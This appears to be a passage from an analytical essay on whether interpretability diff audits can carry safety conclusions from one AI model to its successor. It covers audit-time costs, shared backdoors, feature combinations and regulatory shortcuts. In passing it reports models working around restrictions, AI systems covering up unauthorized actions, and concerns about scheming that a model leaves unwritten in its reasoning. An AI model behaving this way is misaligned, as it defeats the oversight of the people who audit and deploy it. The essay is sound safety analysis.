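| Judgement | 40 | Judgement | 40 |
| Total | 400 | Total | 219 |

On these numbers, the diff audit is about 1.8 times as fast. Of the 181 hours saved, about 100 come from the shorter search. The other 80 or so come from skipping labelling and causal tests that the old audit already covered. This second saving is legitimate only if the old findings still hold.

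### How false alarms set the workload

Nobody can measure the false-alarm rate on real models without an answer key, so the rates in the next table are assumptions too. They apply to a comparison that can flag any number of latents, unlike the DFC, whose reserved share is fixed. Suppose 40 of the 131,072 latents represent changes that matter, and the comparison flags all of them along with some share of the rest. A whole diff audit takes the reading time plus the 160 hours for the other steps.

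| Share of other latents flagged | False alarms | Total candidates | Hours of reading | Whole diff audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 131 | 171 | 29 | 189 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 1,350 | 225 | 385 |
| 5% | 6,552 | 6,592 | 1,099 | 1,259 |

Even at a 1% rate, 97% of the candidates would be false alarms, and the diff audit would take almost as long as the 400-hour fresh one. At 5%, it would take three times as long. These totals are optimistic because they leave out steering tests for false alarms. Each false alarm that still looks convincing after the auditor reads the latent's top texts would need one, which adds an hour.

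Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend screening for possible differences with a crosscoder, then running causal tests. But they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer differences, and checking those false alarms can take up all the time the diff was supposed to save.

### Why faster search has a limited effect

Now suppose that the diff speeds up only the search and the rest of the audit stays the same. If search is a share *s* of the audit and becomes *k* times as fast, then

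speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If search takes 40% of the audit and reuse makes it ten times as fast, the whole audit becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times as fast. A 400-hour audit would then take 256 hours. Even an instant search would make the audit only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 240 hours of work would remain.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of audit time spent on search. If search took 80% of the time, the same tenfold improvement would make the audit 3.6 times as fast. An auditor looking for unknown problems might well spend that much time on search, but one testing a few specific concerns would spend far less.

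A tenfold improvement is also ambitious. It would cut the search from 160 hours to 16, which is enough time to read 96 candidates at 10 minutes each. Every row of the table above has more candidates than that. In this example, training the comparison and re-checking old findings would also add 80 hours, reducing the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 1.2.

### What automated labelling shortens

Automated labelling makes a list of 6,550 latents manageable, but it would also help a fresh audit. If it cut the fresh audit's labelling time from 80 hours to 8, the total would fall to 328 hours, and the diff audit, which already includes automated labels, would be only 1.5 times as fast. Comparing an automated diff with a manual audit would therefore count time saved by automation as time saved by the diff.

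Automation can shorten causal tests too. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude rate the answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength for their two main political features, which would have taken a person many hours. People still have to choose prompts that would reveal the behaviour, notice when steering has merely made the model incoherent, and judge whether the effect matters in ordinary use.

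An auditor also has to check the latents that the automated filter discarded. In the Llama example, Claude discarded about 6,200. Reading a random 300 of them would take 50 hours, nearly as long as reading all 351 it kept. If none of the 300 were relevant, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 of the 6,200 were relevant. With this check, the diff audit takes 269 hours, and its advantage over a fresh audit with automated labels shrinks to a factor of 1.2. Skipping the check is hard to justify, because Claude missed the latent that had rotated most in one of Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agents.

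### When a diff costs more than a fresh audit

In this example, the diff audit takes as long as the 400-hour fresh audit when there are 1,440 candidates to read. If the fresh audit also uses automated labels, the two take equal time at about 1,010 candidates. With a longer list, the diff audit takes more time than a fresh one. Lists are most likely to be this long when the successor has a new architecture or a new pretraining run, because many latents then differ for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

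Repeated training runs can also erase the diff audit's advantage. Since a single DFC may miss a feature, a careful auditor might train five, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did. If each produced 351 candidates and none overlapped, reading them all would take about 290 hours, which exceeds the 240-hour break-even point. Real lists would overlap, but matching them would take some time.

A diff may also be too slow for a short review. The steps other than triage take 160 hours in the example, so they wouldn't fit into a 24-hour review unless several people worked in parallel or did most of the work earlier. For a fine-tuned successor, developers can train a dictionary on an early snapshot and run it on later ones, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, so they don't need to train a new one for the comparison at the end of training.

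Reading only the top of each list saves even more time. At 10 minutes per entry, the 60 entries published for Sonnet 4.5 would take 10 hours. But the features that matter may be further down. An auditor would have to read 573 entries, which would take about 96 hours, to reach all ten latents that Wang and colleagues linked to misalignment in GPT-4o. An auditor who stopped after the first ten entries would finish in under two hours but find only one of those latents.

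## Can a safety conclusion be inherited from the previous model?

Suppose auditors found no hidden objective in a model, and a diff between that model and its successor reveals nothing alarming. The developer would like to conclude that the successor has no hidden objective either. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how much confidence people need, because no audit of either model can provide certainty.

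### The case for inheriting

The case for inheriting a safety conclusion is strongest when the new model is a lightly fine-tuned version of the old one. The new model starts from the old model's weights, so most of its abilities and habits come from a network that auditors have examined and people have used. Any dangerous property that the old model lacked must come from something that fine-tuning changed. Auditors who study only those changes can examine each one more closely than if they audited the whole model again.

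The argument can also be put in terms of probability. A conclusion carries over on a diff alone if the first audit was sound, the comparison missed nothing important, the old findings still hold, and old and new parts don't combine into something harmful. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the chances that each of these conditions fails. Then

P(inherited conclusion is wrong) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄

If each chance is 5%, the total is at most 20%. A fresh audit can also reach the wrong conclusion, so the fair comparison is between this total and the fresh audit's chance of error.

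Frequent releases make inheriting safety conclusions even more attractive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.8*). At that pace, a developer that inherits no conclusions may end up rushing the audit of every model instead of auditing some carefully.

### A flaw that both models share

A diff does not reduce *p*₁, because even a perfect comparison leaves out a backdoor that both models share. A fresh audit would give a second chance to find it. Reusing the tools makes this problem worse, because a dictionary that had no latent for the backdoor in the predecessor will still lack one when applied to the successor.

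One reply is that months of use can expose flaws in the predecessor that auditors overlooked, and each flaw gives them something specific to check in the successor. This works for common problems such as sycophancy, which was obvious within days of the GPT-4o update, but it works badly for behaviour that needs a rare trigger or an opportunity that hasn't come up yet.

Auditors can also compare the successor with the base model. For the SimPO version of Gemma, this produced a list of exclusive latents, while comparing the two chat models directly produced none. The list could include a flaw that both chat models acquired in earlier fine-tuning, but not one from pretraining, because the base model would have it too.

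The most direct remedy is to audit the predecessor again whenever a better tool becomes available, because auditors can then test every model descended from it for any flaw they find. Auditors can also estimate *p*₁ by planting flaws in copies of the predecessor. If they find 16 of 20, their recall is about 80%, at least for flaws that resemble the planted ones.

### Old features in new combinations

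In an example reported by Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda warns that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately silly, but a feature's label describes what the feature responds to and does not limit how later layers use it.

Auditors can't test every combination of latents. In Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoder, pairing 40 important changed latents with the 62,373 shared, unchanged ones would give about 2.5 million combinations. Fine-tuning can also bring together two unchanged latents that rarely coincided before, and the shared latents form nearly two billion pairs.

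Most of these pairs never occur, so auditors could restrict the search to pairs that are active together in the successor but almost never were in the predecessor. They would have to run the old SAE on each model separately. With about 90 latents active per token, as in the published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, each token yields about 4,000 pairs, which a computer can count quickly. Nobody appears to have tried this as a diffing method. It would miss features that work together across many tokens, as the steps of a plan would.

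Behavioural tests address this objection better because they run the whole model, which tests its features in combination even when no one knows which ones interact. An auditor who skips the causal tests of unchanged features should still repeat all the behavioural tests, although these can reveal a harmful combination only if one of their prompts triggers it.

### The same tendency in a more capable model

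The four conditions don't account for the fact that an unchanged tendency can do more harm in a more skilled model. For example, according to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos appeared to be the company's best-aligned model so far, but like Claude Opus 4.6 it sometimes took concerning actions to work around obstacles to a task. It was also much better at software engineering and cybersecurity than any earlier model, so it was more capable of getting around restrictions. A diff with Opus 4.6 could correctly classify the tendency as shared, and an auditor might then skip it.

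People also use more capable models differently. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects them to get more important tasks and less active supervision, so the best-aligned model can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous.

Suppose the predecessor tries to get around a restriction in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Over a million tasks, it would succeed 50 times. If the successor tries half as often but succeeds in half of its attempts, it would succeed 250 times. An audit that measured only how often each model tries would report an improvement.

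People who defend inheriting safety conclusions can accept this and still avoid repeating most of the audit. The feature, its label and its steering effect may be unchanged, in which case auditors only have to reassess what the new model could do with the feature. To do that, they need earlier audit reports to include the tendencies that auditors noticed and considered harmless, as well as the dangerous findings.

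### Errors that add up over generations

Each diff audit inherits the misses of the ones before it. Assume that the first audit missed two problems, that each new generation adds five, and that a diff audit finds 80% of the new ones, which the developer then fixes. One new problem per generation goes unnoticed, so after *n* generations the number of hidden problems is

2 + *n* × 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 + *n*

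After four generations, six undetected problems remain. A fresh audit of the whole model that finds 80% of them, independently of what earlier auditors found, would leave about one (1.2). The table applies the same assumptions to three policies, each starting from the two problems the first audit missed.

| Policy | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
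| Diff audits only | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Full audit every second generation | 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Full audit every generation | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A full audit every second generation gets nearly all the benefit of a full audit every generation. Under the earlier assumptions about hours per audit, this schedule would take 1,238 hours over four generations, compared with 876 for diffs alone and 1,600 for full audits every generation.

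The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If three of the six hidden problems are undetectable with the auditors' tools, a fresh audit with those tools finds 80% of the other three and leaves 3.6. A full re-audit should therefore use different methods or a different team, not just repeat the first audit on the new weights. The calculation also assumes that old problems persist. If further training happens to remove some, as it might, diffs alone would do better than they do in the table.

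### Why programmers can skip tests and auditors usually can't

Programmers use a more rigorous version of this shortcut in regression testing, which means rerunning a program's existing tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. When there are thousands of tests, running only those that the change could affect saves time. Rothermel and Harrold's *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* selects these tests by comparing the control flow graphs of the old and new versions, which map the possible routes through each program, and picking the tests that execute changed code. The paper proves that under certain conditions this selection is safe, meaning it catches every fault that the full set of old tests would catch.

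The logic is that a test must give the same result as before if it runs only unchanged code. The table breaks this inference into parts and compares an ordinary program with a fine-tuned model.

| What skipping a test relies on | Ordinary program | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing exactly what changed | Yes, from the code | Yes for weights, but only roughly for features |
| Knowing which parts a test uses | Yes, by recording what it runs | Yes for weights, but only roughly for features |
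| Tests that avoid the changed parts | Often many | Almost none |
| The same input giving the same output when nothing has changed | Usually, if data and settings stay fixed | Only if the auditor removes the randomness in how the model picks words |
| A correct result the first time | Usually easy to check | Doubtful if the model recognised the test |

Models fail most clearly on the third row. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network, and a dense model uses all its weights on every token, so every test uses some changed weights. The programmers' rule, applied strictly, would select every test. An exception would be a mixture-of-experts model in which the developer retrained only one expert and froze everything else, because a test whose tokens never reached that expert would give the same output as before.

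Model diffing avoids this by treating features like lines of code and skipping those that look unchanged. But the proof doesn't extend to features, because they are estimates, and crosscoders can miss real changes in the latents they classify as shared.

Even in software, safe test selection guarantees only that the selected tests do as well as the full set of old tests. It doesn't guarantee that the old tests were any good, or that they cover what the new version adds. A bug that no old test checked for will go undetected even when the selection is safe. Similarly, even a perfect diff between two models won't reveal a backdoor they share.

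### Is there a complete audit to inherit?

So far the argument has assumed that auditors once examined the whole predecessor. Nobody has done this for current frontier models, in the sense of breaking the network into understandable parts and describing how they work together. Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to do this, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) by Jack Lindsey, whose 2024 note introduced crosscoders. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

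Lindsey explains the change mainly by present needs, and doesn't present it as an admission that full decomposition is impossible. AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions, so developers need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers also risk losing written reasoning as a source of evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

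A safety conclusion based on a model's written reasoning is harder to carry over to a successor that can do the same reasoning silently. Suppose auditors read the predecessor's reasoning and found no sign of scheming. The successor might produce equally clean text because it leaves any scheming unwritten. The old conclusion would then need new support from the successor's internals, which is where a complete audit would have been most useful.

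Others have also found the field's maps of models incomplete. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024–2025 different teams mapping the features of the same AI were reporting different results. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes interpretability as very far from solved and quotes Chris Olah, a leading researcher at Anthropic, on the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

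The main dissent is Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which extends his claim about readable neurons to models with up to trillions of parameters. He could interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model, but he reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99–100% of them easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. If language models turn out to be as legible, a nearly complete audit might become possible. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, though. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

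Auditors can therefore carry over only limited statements to a successor model today, such as "we searched one layer for signs of deception with this dictionary and found none". They can check the scope of each statement against the new model, but they can't do this for "the model is safe" unless someone writes down which statements it is based on.

### How developers and rules already rely on earlier models

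Developers do inherit safety conclusions, but mostly from behavioural evidence. A detailed example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the tests the company ran before releasing the model in May. The card relies partly on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed, as well as on the direct predecessor, Opus 4.7.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8. It skipped expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance. Mythos Preview had gone through both, and Anthropic had concluded that it did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. On automated AI research, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of the speed of progress due to Mythos, and did not think the model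 was close to replacing the company's researchers. Since Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos, the card states that "both conclusions carry over directly". Anthropic did not repeat its internal survey, but it collected new examples of the model's failures from a sample of about 5,600 work sessions.

This reasoning treats Mythos's abilities as an upper bound on Opus 4.8's. If Mythos can't do something dangerous and Opus 4.8 is worse at every relevant skill, Opus 4.8 can't do it either. The inference is sound when one model is weaker at all of those skills, but Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos in two tests, and Anthropic had to explain why.

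- In a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades the screening used by gene synthesis companies, the grader credited Opus 4.8 with success for 7 of 10 pathogens and Mythos with none. Anthropic believes that the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos, and it doesn't rely on this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.
- In a test of predicting how well RNA sequences work, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 over all sequences and Mythos 0.768. Anthropic added a measure that covers only the top 5%, where Opus scored −0.029 and Mythos 0.214.

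The second explanation is sensible, because a laboratory would make only the best candidates. But the company added this measure after a result had gone against its conclusion, so the bound depends partly on judgement. The bound would be better supported if an outside evaluator set the measures in advance.

Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold for novel weapons between the two models' assessments. The old definition covered AI that could significantly help threat actors, while the new one covers only AI that could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier arguments still apply. Mowshowitz replies in thezvi that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. If he is right, inheriting the safety conclusion is still logically valid, because a model below the old threshold is also below the new one, but being below the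 new one is less reassuring.

Mowshowitz thinks it was fair for Anthropic not to write a new Risk Report, its comprehensive assessment of all its models, for Opus 4.8. He is less happy that it skipped manual testing, because he thinks developers should keep up good habits and get the practice. He also warns of double counting, where a company holds back a model because it is too dangerous, then uses that model's existence to argue that a weaker one needs no extra precautions. He doesn't think this happened here, since Anthropic's concern about Mythos was mainly its cyber capabilities, but he thinks it is worth watching for.

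A model's tendencies can't be bounded in this way. A less capable model may be more willing to deceive, or easier to manipulate. Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos. It was better aligned than Opus 4.7 on most measures, but somewhat less robust in several settings where it acted as an agent, for example against malicious instructions hidden in material it read. Anthropic therefore ran a new alignment assessment, which included new work on the model's internals, such as suppressing its representations of being tested. Anthropic also considered how the model could cause harm by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments, because it was releasing Opus 4.8 to the general public.

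Anthropic later applied similar reasoning to Claude Opus 5. The company had rated Claude Fable 5's alignment risk very low, and it gave Opus 5 the same rating because Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparable shortcut in Europe. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they don't have to do this for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

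According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models unless they demonstrate that a model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code. That judgement depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

Benchmarks are a reasonable way to compare what two models can do, but they are poor evidence that the models have the same goals or would behave alike outside a test, and they don't compare internals at all. So neither the Code's exemption nor the Opus 4.8 card is a precedent for using a diff to justify inheriting an interpretability conclusion.

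### When should auditors start again?

A developer that inherits some conclusions needs rules for when to stop. The objections suggest several events that should trigger a full re-audit:

- a new pretraining run or architecture, since the successor no longer starts from the audited weights
- a large gain in capability, or a release that gives the model more autonomy, better tools or many more users
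- a failed re-check, for example when steering with an important feature no longer has its old effect
- the discovery of a serious flaw that an earlier audit in the same line missed, since this means that its recall was lower than the auditors thought
- a fixed number of generations or months, whatever the other triggers indicate

Existing policies contain parts of this list, but for general risk assessments rather than interpretability audits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, calls for Risk Reports every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. With a release every six weeks, two to four models could come out between reports. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them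 in training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or deploy them internally.

A capability trigger needs a fixed starting point. Suppose each release gains 4 points on some index and a gain of 10 points triggers a full audit. If the developer always compares with the previous release, the trigger never fires. If it compares with the last model that had a full audit, the third release triggers an audit because the total gain has reached 12 points.

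Anthropic's policy requires a published risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks the company has publicly analysed. Every major release comes with a system card that includes some risk analysis. The rule is weaker if a short analysis that relies on an earlier one counts, because the next model is then compared with the latest release instead of the last model analysed in full. Auditors could avoid this problem by recording, next to each inherited conclusion, the last model on which someone tested it.
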